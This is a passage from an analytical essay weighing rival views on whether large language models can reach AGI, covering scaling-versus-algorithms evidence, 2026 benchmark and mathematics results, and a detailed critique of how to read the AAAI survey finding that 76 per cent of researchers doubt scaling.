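Each of these positions suits the employer of someone who holds it. Amodei runs Anthropic and owns part of it. By his own figures, its revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 or 10 billion in 2025, and the company needs investors who believe that present methods will keep yielding returns. Hassabis works for Alphabet, which has a very large research staff. He called the depth of that staff an advantage in the same answer in which he said that breakthroughs were probably necessary. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company building world models for industry, according to *'I think he's completely deluded': Yann LeCun on Dario Amodei* (Constantin, 2026). *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June he was warning of a "big bubble explosion" among AI laboratories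 while raising $1 billion for his own alternative.

Chollet co-founded a start-up, Ndea, to develop AI that learns by writing programs. Marcus has founded AI companies and now earns money from books, talks and a newsletter whose main subject is scepticism about LLMs. Rossi's employer, IBM, sells AI to businesses and is developing the kind of hybrid she recommends. Khoja works for an organisation whose warnings about AI sound more urgent if AGI is near. The four San Diego scholars earn university salaries and have no obvious product to sell, though making a bold claim in *Nature* can help an academic career.

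None of this shows that any of them is wrong, since who owns shares in AMI Labs doesn't affect whether video is harder to predict than text. An interest can also result from a belief, because people who are convinced of something tend to end up in jobs that reward the conviction. Amodei wrote down his hypothesis in 2017, about four years before Anthropic existed. LeCun told his Davos audience that his opinion of LLMs had made him unpopular at Meta, and he left a secure position there to act on it.

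A person's stake in a claim matters more when only that person can see the evidence for it. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20 per cent less productive. Amodei answered that within Anthropic the gain was "really unambiguous". He may well be right, but outsiders can't check this as they could check whether shops sell a robot that does housework.

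How people spend money can also be evidence of what they believe, but it is easy to misread. Hassabis asked why companies that believe AGI is close would bother with advertising. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if he expected a "country of geniuses" within a few years. Amodei answered that a company that commits to $1 trillion of computing a year and then earns $800 billion goes bankrupt. He can be confident about the technology and still spend cautiously because he is unsure how fast customers will pay for it.

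| Position | Claim about LLMs | What is said to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough (Amodei; with one exception, Khoja and Hiscott) | Broader training, reinforcement learning and long contexts will probably take them to AGI | Mostly more computing and more varied training; for Khoja and Hiscott, also a standard breakthrough in long-term memory |
| One or two breakthroughs short (Hassabis) | A key component of AGI, possibly the only one | Continual learning, better memory, long-term planning, original ideas |
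| Wrong base (LeCun) | Good at language, code and mathematics; not a route to human-level AI | A world model learned from video and other sensory data |
| Skill is not intelligence (Chollet) | Training buys skill at known tasks | Efficient learning of tasks unlike the training data |
| Rules as well as networks (Marcus, Rossi) | Strong on patterns, unreliable alone when a task needs exact rules | Symbolic reasoning, built in or attached |
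| Already there (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks) | The leading models have general intelligence now | Nothing that the term requires |
| Poor concept or poor goal (LeCun, Rossi) | The question is badly framed, whatever LLMs can do | A better target, such as speed of learning or support for human work |

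## The points in dispute and the evidence on each

Most of these positions imply something about what AI systems should and shouldn't be able to do, so test results can count for or against them. The 2026 results count equally against the view that larger models alone would be enough to reach AGI and the view that LLMs can only repeat their training data. They are much weaker evidence for choosing between the positions of Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun.

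### Scale or new methods

If scale drives progress, models trained with more computation should perform better, and models trained with equal computation should perform about equally well, regardless of when they were built. If new methods drive progress, later models should outperform earlier ones trained with the same amount of computation.

Anthropic's recent models fit the second prediction better. Jared Kaplan, who worked out the 2020 scaling laws with colleagues at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. If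 the largest training runs had kept growing fourfold a year from there, they would have reached about 1.3 × 10^27 by 2026, more than ten times Anthropic's figure. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed that the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that the very largest Claude models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

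Kaplan also stresses that pre-training loss measures the raw text predictor and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. In both cases ability rose without a matching improvement in text prediction, though the exact gaps mean little because testers used different settings for different models and each company measures loss on its own data.

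But pre-training has not run its course. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gives to the right next token, so the slower rate raises the typical *p* by 2 per cent a year and the faster one by 17 per cent.

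Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, including the shift to reasoning models. People who said in late 2024 that pre-training had stalled were largely right about OpenAI for another year, until it began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

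The curve plots loss against date, so it doesn't show whether larger training runs caused the recent drop. A larger share of code in the training data, for example, could lower the loss on code without any increase in scale. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would come close to answering the question. The sample is also small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement.

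*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to divide the credit more formally. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model of capability *C* should score σ(α(*C* − *D*)) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent and α sets its steepness. When *C* equals *D*, the score is 50 per cent. The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

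They then assumed that *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computing used in training and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, within which Meta had changed the scale but not the training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. With *k* fixed at that value, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so algorithms account for slightly more than half of the gain and computing for the rest. But the estimate of *k* is based on only twelve models, and the plausible range for the yearly factor runs from 1, which would mean that algorithms contributed nothing, to 50.

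Ho and colleagues found that the speed of progress nearly doubled in about April 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes a speed-up on three of four measures to reasoning models. But the first reasoning model, o1, appeared in September 2024, so that explanation doesn't fit the April date well. It fits METR's measure better, where Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change in October. The detection method is also prone to false positives, reporting an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

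The contributions of scale and better methods may not be separable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the innovations it tested save little computation, less than tenfold altogether. The big savings came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer and from finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which one design saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25, so a company that never scaled up would hardly notice the improvement.

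Much of the progress credited to better algorithms may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public recipes and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of Anthropic's ceiling, so the ratio could be quite different for large models. Amodei lists the amount and breadth of data among the few things that matter, so he could count a good part of this gain as evidence for his view.

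Finding new methods also takes computing. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Under that formula, a laboratory that doubles its computing for experiments without hiring anyone makes software progress 37 per cent faster. Kaplan likewise calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

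This evidence counts against the claim that larger LLMs alone will reach AGI, because much of the progress since 2023 came from better data, more reinforcement learning and many small adjustments to transformers. Amodei and Hassabis both expected those changes to help, so the evidence does little to settle their dispute.

### Going beyond the training data

If LLMs can only rearrange their training data, they should fail at problems whose solutions nobody has published. If they learn something more general, they should solve some of these problems, and more of them as they improve.

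On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and no proof of it existed for a model to memorise. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and passed both Lean's core checker and a second, independently written checker. The proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

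Alpöge guided Claude by choosing an easier setting to start in and then another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and he says Claude proposed an important step near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), *Quanta Magazine* contrasted the months of expert guidance Claude received with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told the magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

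Claude did recombine published work, as a sceptic could point out from that last remark, but mathematicians do the same. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as staying within the training data because its ingredients were there, then being confined to that data is not much of a limit, and the claim no longer predicts any particular failure. A narrower objection still stands, because Riemann posed the question and Alpöge chose where to look, and Hassabis's complaint was that models are poor at finding questions worth asking. OpenAI's single-prompt results weaken the point about guidance but not the one about questions.

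In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results humans achieved in the past decade. This is evidence against the explanation that AI merely tries enormous numbers of candidates until one disproves a conjecture, because counterexamples should then dominate its results.

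The strongest version of the memorisation claim is therefore wrong. In mathematics, though, a program can check exactly whether a model has succeeded, and it is still uncertain how far the ability extends to other fields. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them, but a program can check this work too. A new theory in history or economics would be better evidence, though people would take much longer to agree that it was right.

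### Easy questions

Marcus and Rossi expect neural networks without explicit rules to keep making absurd mistakes even as they master hard subjects. Researchers who think current methods are enough to reach AGI expect these mistakes to become rarer as models improve.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test around such mistakes. They wrote new questions that are easy to explain, need no expertise and make a wrong answer look ridiculous. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front are not steaming. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The finished test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

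The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on every attempt at every variant of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent (range 80.5 to 92.4). Yet each of the five could get every group of variants right if allowed several attempts, so they have the ability but don't use it consistently. This matters when one step depends on another, because a model that is 97 per cent accurate on each step, with independent errors, would complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time.

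The test includes only questions that at least one model got wrong, so its results overstate how often models fail at ordinary easy questions. Each task is also a single exchange without tools, whereas an agent might crop the picture and look again. A comparison with AGI depends on how people would do under the same strict rule, and many people would miscount the mugs at least once in sixteen pictures.

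Visual perception accounts for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helps much less with it than with text and symbols. This supports Khoja and Hiscott, who argued a year earlier that many apparent failures of reasoning were failures to see. It weakens the old argument based on arithmetic mistakes. It also gives some support to LeCun's view that training on text falls short on vision, although these models had trained on images as well. The gap between what a model can do at best and what it does every time ranges from 7.6 percentage points in the most reliable model to 80.1 in the least reliable. This range favours the other side, because it is what one would expect if further improvement of the same kind keeps closing the gap. If the gap stayed the same through several more generations of models, that would support Marcus.

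### Long pieces of real work

If Amodei is right, each generation of models should succeed at whole jobs more often. If Hassabis is right, models should do well on self-contained tasks but lag on work that needs judgement, or knowledge that an employee picks up over months.

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges consider its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3 per cent for that model and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, and the last doubling came within about two months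 of Astra's release. Many of the projects have no automatic checker, so the rise is some evidence against the idea that progress stops where work is hard to check.

Epoch AI got a less favourable result in the same month. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

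The two results are compatible. A freelance brief has to contain what a stranger needs to know, whereas a research group has standards and habits that nobody has fully written down. An average of 82 per cent with no passes also suggests that the work was mostly fine but had flaws for which a demanding employer would reject it.

The Epoch result fits Hassabis's view, since originality and judgement are on his list of what is missing. But it comes from a single point in time, and the *Remote Labor Index* would have looked far worse in October 2025. Amodei's explanation will look better if scores on Epoch's tasks rise over the next year as freelance scores did, and Hassabis's will look better if they stay near 80 while freelance scores approach 100.

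Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR's older test, which estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, is mostly saturated, according to the forum post *My picture of the present in AI*. Replacing it requires longer tasks, and a task that takes a person a month is expensive to create, test on people and grade.

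### Learning on the job and acting in the physical world

The measurements of long-term memory are older and less conclusive. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories dates from October 2025. Khoja and Hiscott described how models work around the gap by keeping everything in the context window, a "capability contortion" that gives an impression of memory but isn't practical over weeks or months. Each new session starts from scratch. In August 2025, Amodei had suggested that developers might let a model update its parameters while it works through a long context, which would turn the workaround into actual learning.

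A zero on such a test shows that a faculty is missing, but not how much its absence limits the system. Work on the Riemann proof went on for months, so findings from one session had to be carried into the next. Alpöge surely remembered some of them, and notes and finished code could have preserved more. Amodei can cite this as a very long project that succeeded without continual learning. Hassabis can reply that the human on the team did learn continually.

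Chollet's ARC puzzles don't decide this either, because a model can learn the rule of a new puzzle within minutes without retaining it. A fair test would be to give one model the same job for six months, let it keep any notes, and compare its work in the last week with its work in the first, and with a new employee's work over the same period.

LeCun expects robots built on language models to do poorly in unfamiliar places, and robots with world models learned from video to do better. Both approaches have had some success. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, is a model of web text and images that was further trained to write out a robot arm's movements as if they were words. It succeeded 62 per cent of the time in situations outside its robot training, compared with 32 per cent for a predecessor without the web training, so knowledge from the web carried over to physical tasks. V-JEPA 2, which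 LeCun's colleagues at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen, with success rates of 65 to 80 per cent.

These figures come from different robots doing different tasks, so they can't be compared directly, and they illustrate the two routes better than they describe the robots of late 2026. V-JEPA 2 was trained on only a small amount of robot data, as one would expect from LeCun's argument. But moving a cup is still far from doing housework, and a company could combine the two kinds of model.

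### When an LLM succeeds with help

Nearly all the successes above came from an LLM with additions. Claude used Lean to check its steps, agents on freelance projects have software that runs their commands, and all the leading models were trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. People with opposite views can therefore cite the same result.

The case for crediting the LLM is that everything else is useless without it. For example, mathematicians had the proof assistant Lean for years, but it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis by itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka divides the work in a similar way: pre-training gives a model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and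 the harness lets the model apply it.

The case against reverses the experiment by keeping the text predictor and removing the additions, which also removes much of the ability. The three Claude Sonnet models that had equal losses but unequal scores come close to showing this, as does GPT-4.5's lower score than o3's. Without Lean, hardly anyone would have believed a proof that runs to more than 250,000 pages when written out. Marcus can add that Lean is a very pure form of symbolic AI, since its rules were designed by people, not learned by a network from examples.

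Both arguments are sound, and they don't conflict. When a result needs two things at once, each can look like the whole cause, just as either the length or the width of a field can seem responsible for its area. This is why there is no good answer to the question of what share of the Riemann proof belongs to the LLM.

The success counts against the view that larger LLMs alone are enough and supports the view that LLMs need a few additions, because the system that succeeded combined an LLM with other components. It also counts somewhat against LeCun's view, since the component that produced the mathematical ideas was still an LLM, though he has always acknowledged that LLMs are good at mathematics.

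The kind of addition matters too. Reinforcement learning changes the network itself, so its successes count as successes of LLMs in the usual present-day sense of the term. Lean is a separate program, but a mathematician who needs a proof checker is no less generally intelligent for it, so it seems unfair to count one against a model. If developers had to build a new checker by hand for each profession, however, the generality would come from the developers. That is roughly Sutton's complaint about practice environments, and the rise in scores on the *Remote Labor Index* is the best evidence so far that his complaint may be wrong.

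### Results that would change minds

A position that can absorb any outcome predicts nothing, so it is worth fixing in advance what would count against each one.

One test is whether a model can learn one employer's preferences as well as a good human assistant does in six months. If models still fail it in 2028, despite much longer contexts and continued gains on self-contained projects, Amodei should lose confidence. If a model with fixed parameters passed using only its notes, Hassabis would have to drop continual learning from his list. If a model passed by changing its own parameters, both could claim to have been right.

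It would count against LeCun's view if a robot running on a language model, with no separately trained world model, could do a day's housework in a home it had never seen. To support his view, a planner trained on video would have to beat the best LLM-based systems at the same task, with the same robot and no more data. Even impressive results in mathematics won't settle the dispute, because LeCun had already conceded that language models could do well there.

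Testing Chollet's view requires controlling what a system has practised. Hassabis's proposal to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 would do this, though discovering relativity is a very high bar and a less famous discovery would be enough. The strongest evidence against Marcus's view would be a model that always applied exact rules correctly to unfamiliar cases, without running code or using a checker. The top scores on *Humanity's First Exam* are getting close to that for text, but not yet for pictures.

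Anyone who still believes that scale alone is enough needs a more demanding chart than the one Raschka asked for. It would plot scores on real work, instead of loss, against the size of the training run, with the same training recipe throughout. Companies probably already have most of the data. If scores kept rising steeply, sceptics would have to explain how that happened without changing anything but scale.

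## How to read the finding that 76 per cent of researchers doubt scaling

People who argue about scaling tend to quote a survey whose results the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. In the report, *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76 per cent of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The report's sentence on this, on page 66, summarises the answers and puts the subject of the question in quotation marks. The finding is good evidence that many researchers doubted scaling, but much weaker evidence about whether LLMs lead to AGI. It also describes opinion at a time when the first reasoning models were only months old.

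### Who answered

Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president at the time, chose 24 experienced researchers to write about 17 topics, and they worked together from summer 2024 to spring 2025. AAAI's staff also surveyed its wider community, and 475 people replied. Of these, 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent gave corporate research. About 20 per cent were students. Some 53 per cent of respondents came from North America, 20 per cent from Asia and 19 per cent from Europe.

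The 475 respondents did not all answer every question, because AAAI grouped the questions by topic and let people choose which groups to answer. Just over 55 per cent answered the block on reasoning, but 31 per cent answered the one on embodied AI (robots and other machines with bodies). Thirty-six per cent answered the block on hype, according to *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter that the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired.

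Some of the other totals can be worked out from the decimals. The chapter on ethics gives percentages such as 58.75, 49.38 and 71.88. These are 94, 79 and 115 out of 160, and no smaller total produces all three. About 160 people therefore probably answered, a third of the 475. The same arithmetic gives 167 people for AI agents and 262 for reasoning. The reasoning figure is 55.2 per cent of 475, which matches the share AAAI states and suggests that the method works.

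We can't work out how many people answered the AGI question from the percentages, because whole percentages such as 76 fit too many totals. TechSpot and other outlets reported the figure as a share of all 475 respondents, but that is the total for the whole survey. If the AGI question drew about as many people as the other topics did, between 150 and 260 answered it.

### Sampling error and non-response

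Sampling error comes from asking a random sample instead of everyone. For a share *p* among *n* people, the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 0.76 and all 475 answered, the margin is 3.8 percentage points either way. If 262 answered, as on reasoning, it is 5.2 points. If only 31 per cent (147 people) answered, as on embodied AI, it is 6.9 points, which gives a range of 69 to 83 per cent. Doubters are a clear majority even at the bottom of that range.

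But the formula assumes that the people who answered were a random sample. In the AAAI survey, people chose whether to reply and then which topics to answer questions on. This can cause non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the 475, or 285 people, doubted scaling and the other 190 did not. The doubters might have been more willing to answer questions about AGI, perhaps because they were tired of hearing that it was imminent. If 42 per cent of them answered, compared with 20 per cent of the others, AAAI would have received 120 doubtful answers and 38 others. The survey would then have shown 76 per cent doubting scaling, when the true figure was 60. That error of 16 points is more than twice the larger sampling margin, and it would have been just as big in a survey of 5,000 people with the same response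 rates.

The bias could equally run the other way. If 85 per cent of researchers doubted scaling, but only 30 per cent of the doubters responded compared with 54 per cent of the believers, the result would again be 76 per cent.

If doubters were really a minority, they must have been more than about 3.2 times as likely to answer as everyone else. This is because the odds among those who answer equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' response rates, and 76 to 24 is odds of about 3.2 to 1. That ratio seems high for one stage of selection, but over two stages, doubters would only need to be about 1.8 times as likely to take part at each. So it is fairly safe to say that most of AAAI's community doubted scaling, though it is much less certain that the share was as high as three quarters.

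People sometimes decline a survey because of their opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which had invited about 20,000. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI who later sat on its panel, was invited but declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others with his views did the same, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

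Respondents to the AAAI survey mostly chose topics close to their own work. Of those who answered on reasoning, 79 per cent called the subject relevant to their research, and AAAI warns of self-selection in its chapters on embodied AI and hype. It is hard to guess which way self-selection would skew the answers on AGI, since enthusiasts and exasperated sceptics both have a reason to respond.

### "Scaling up current AI approaches"

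AAAI asked about all current approaches, not only LLMs. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result as doubt about scaling LLMs. That inference is logically valid because LLMs are among those approaches, so at least 76 per cent of the same respondents should doubt larger LLMs. But each respondent had to decide which approaches the question covered. One may have pictured ChatGPT with more chips, and another the full range of work shown at an AAAI conference, including theorem provers and football-playing robots.

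Calling LLMs a "dead end" departs further from what AAAI asked, which was whether scaling would be enough, not whether LLMs would contribute. Hassabis, Marcus and LeCun could all have given a doubtful answer, though they want different remedies, so you can't tell from a doubtful answer which remedy a respondent prefers. LeCun has called the neuro-symbolic methods that Marcus favours "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025).

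Other parts of the survey suggest that many respondents found LLMs useful. In the block on AI agents, LLMs were the most commonly used technique, reported by 29 per cent, and 51.5 per cent thought systems of several cooperating LLMs were essential for sustainable AI. In the block on factuality, 73 per cent rated research on new neural-network designs as important or very important, so they had not given up on neural networks. AAAI (2025) took a similar position in comments to the US government, crediting LLMs with "significant advances" and expecting techniques from other branches of AI to help with their limits.

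In the same block of questions on AGI, 77 per cent of respondents prioritised an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. According to TechSpot, 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until developers had full safety controls. They may have thought AGI achievable and worth pursuing, but someone who thinks AGI impossible would also see no need for a halt.

Asking whether scaling will yield AGI assumes that AGI has yet to arrive, so the question fits some combinations of views badly. David Danks, for example, is one of the four San Diego scholars who argue that AGI is already here. He also co-wrote *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), which describes six directions that could follow today's neural networks, including neuro-symbolic, embodied and quantum AI. He can consistently hold that LLMs have general intelligence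 and that research should explore beyond them, but he has no natural answer to the question.

Interviews leave more room for positions between the extremes. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, many of whom expected the first human-level AI to resemble current LLMs, probably scaled up, with some new tweaks and extra software around the model. The sample is too small and narrow to represent the field, but if AAAI had asked these experts whether scaling current approaches would yield AGI, their answers would have depended on whether they counted a tweak as a new approach.

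### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, meant odds of about 65 per cent. He later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Kent told the story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, where he argued for attaching numbers to such words.

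Organisations that took this advice chose different numbers. Since 2015, US intelligence agencies have used "unlikely" for probabilities of 20 to 45 per cent and "very unlikely" for 5 to 20 per cent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "unlikely" for any probability up to 33 per cent and "very unlikely" for any up to 10 per cent. A researcher who gives scaling a 40 per cent chance could therefore call its success "unlikely" on the US scale but not on the IPCC's.

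Printing a scale beside the question does not ensure that people interpret the words the same way. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The volunteers' answers varied widely and tended to be closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, even among those who could see the official definitions. AI researchers work with probabilities more often than most people, so they may be more consistent, but they have no shared convention for these words.

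The effect on the AAAI figure could be large. Suppose that the 24 per cent who did not choose either doubtful answer gave scaling a 60 per cent chance on average. If the doubters meant 5 per cent, the average across all respondents was 18 per cent. If they meant 40 per cent, it was 45 per cent. The headline would be the same in both cases, although the field would have nearly ruled scaling out in the first and be close to undecided in the second. Separate figures for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" would narrow the range of possible averages, but the 76 per cent figure combines them.

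The finding also doesn't show that the other 24 per cent believe scaling will lead to AGI. In a University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 24 per cent of AI researchers disagreed that AGI is inevitable, but the other 76 per cent did not all agree: 51 per cent agreed and 25 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* avoids this confusion by reporting the share of experts who didn't know. When the centre asked whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, 49 per cent thought it unlikely, 45 per cent thought it likely and 6 per cent said they didn't know.

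### How much symbolic AI?

Respondents' answers to the survey's questions on reasoning also indicate what they thought was missing. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques, the rule-based kind of AI, human-level reasoning would require. In response, 61.8 per cent said half or more, including 24.8 per cent who said three quarters or more. The remaining 38.2 per cent said a quarter or less.

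These shares correspond to 162, 65 and 100 of the 262 people who answered. The 162 are a solid majority of that group but only 34 per cent of everyone surveyed, and most of them had said that reasoning was relevant to their own research. Subtracting 65 from 162 leaves 97 people, or 37 per cent of those who answered, who put the minimum at half or between half and three quarters.

It is hard to know what any of the respondents were measuring. A percentage of symbolic techniques could refer to lines of code, computing time or how much of the credit the rules deserve. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on both Claude and Lean, and nobody could say whether that made the work half symbolic or one-tenth symbolic. Someone unsure how to answer may well choose the middle of the scale. The 50 per cent figure itself therefore means little, though the answers are decent evidence that people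 who study reasoning expected explicit rules to matter a good deal.

Only 23.7 per cent of the same people thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4 per cent thought that it must guarantee correct results. Their expectation about symbolic methods is more interesting because it didn't simply follow from how they defined reasoning.

AAAI also asked whether neural networks alone would be enough for human-level intelligence. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that 84 per cent thought they would not, and Scientific American, in an article first published in *Nature*, describes the share as "the vast majority". This is a different question from whether scaling current approaches would lead to AGI, which 76 per cent doubted. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves Olympiad problems, combines a neural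 network with symbolic methods. It existed when AAAI ran the survey, so it was a current approach but not a neural network alone. A researcher who expected larger systems of this type to reach AGI would have said no to neural networks alone and yes to scaling current approaches. The eight-point gap between the two results doesn't measure how many researchers held this view, because different respondents may have answered each question.

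### What the respondents had seen

The survey took place between summer 2024, when the panel began work, and March 2025, when the report was published. According to its text, the chapter on agents was written in late 2024. The chapter on factuality reports that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic got fewer than half the questions right on a test of short factual answers.

Respondents would have used models such as GPT-4o and perhaps o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. A few may have answered after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. None had seen GPT-5, or an agent that could do much paid work. Scores on the *Remote Labor Index* rose sharply after the survey.

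The doubters may not have changed their minds since the survey. Much of the progress came from reinforcement learning, better data and changes to the network, which a respondent who expected scaling to fall short could take as confirmation. The phrase "current AI approaches" also covers more methods now. AAAI's chapter on reasoning mentions "large reasoning models" alongside neuro-symbolic methods as research that was addressing the weaknesses of LLMs, so it treats those weaknesses as unsolved. By late 2026 every leading laboratory sold reasoning models. If AAAI repeated the question today and doubt fell to 50 per cent, some of the fall would come from people whose opinions had not changed but who were judging a longer list of methods.

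The University College London survey came out in March 2026, a year after AAAI's, but O'Donovan and colleagues collected the answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024, before OpenAI had previewed o1. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. Their response rate of 7.6 per cent is higher because it counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They didn't define AGI or ask about scaling. AAAI returned to AGI in December 2025 with a video discussion among experts, not a new survey, as AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes.

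The two surveys are easy to reconcile. If both samples reflected the same field, at least 27 per cent of researchers (51 + 76 − 100) would believe both that AGI is inevitable and that scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce it. They would expect someone to invent a new approach, but neither survey included a question about what it might be.

### Five better questions

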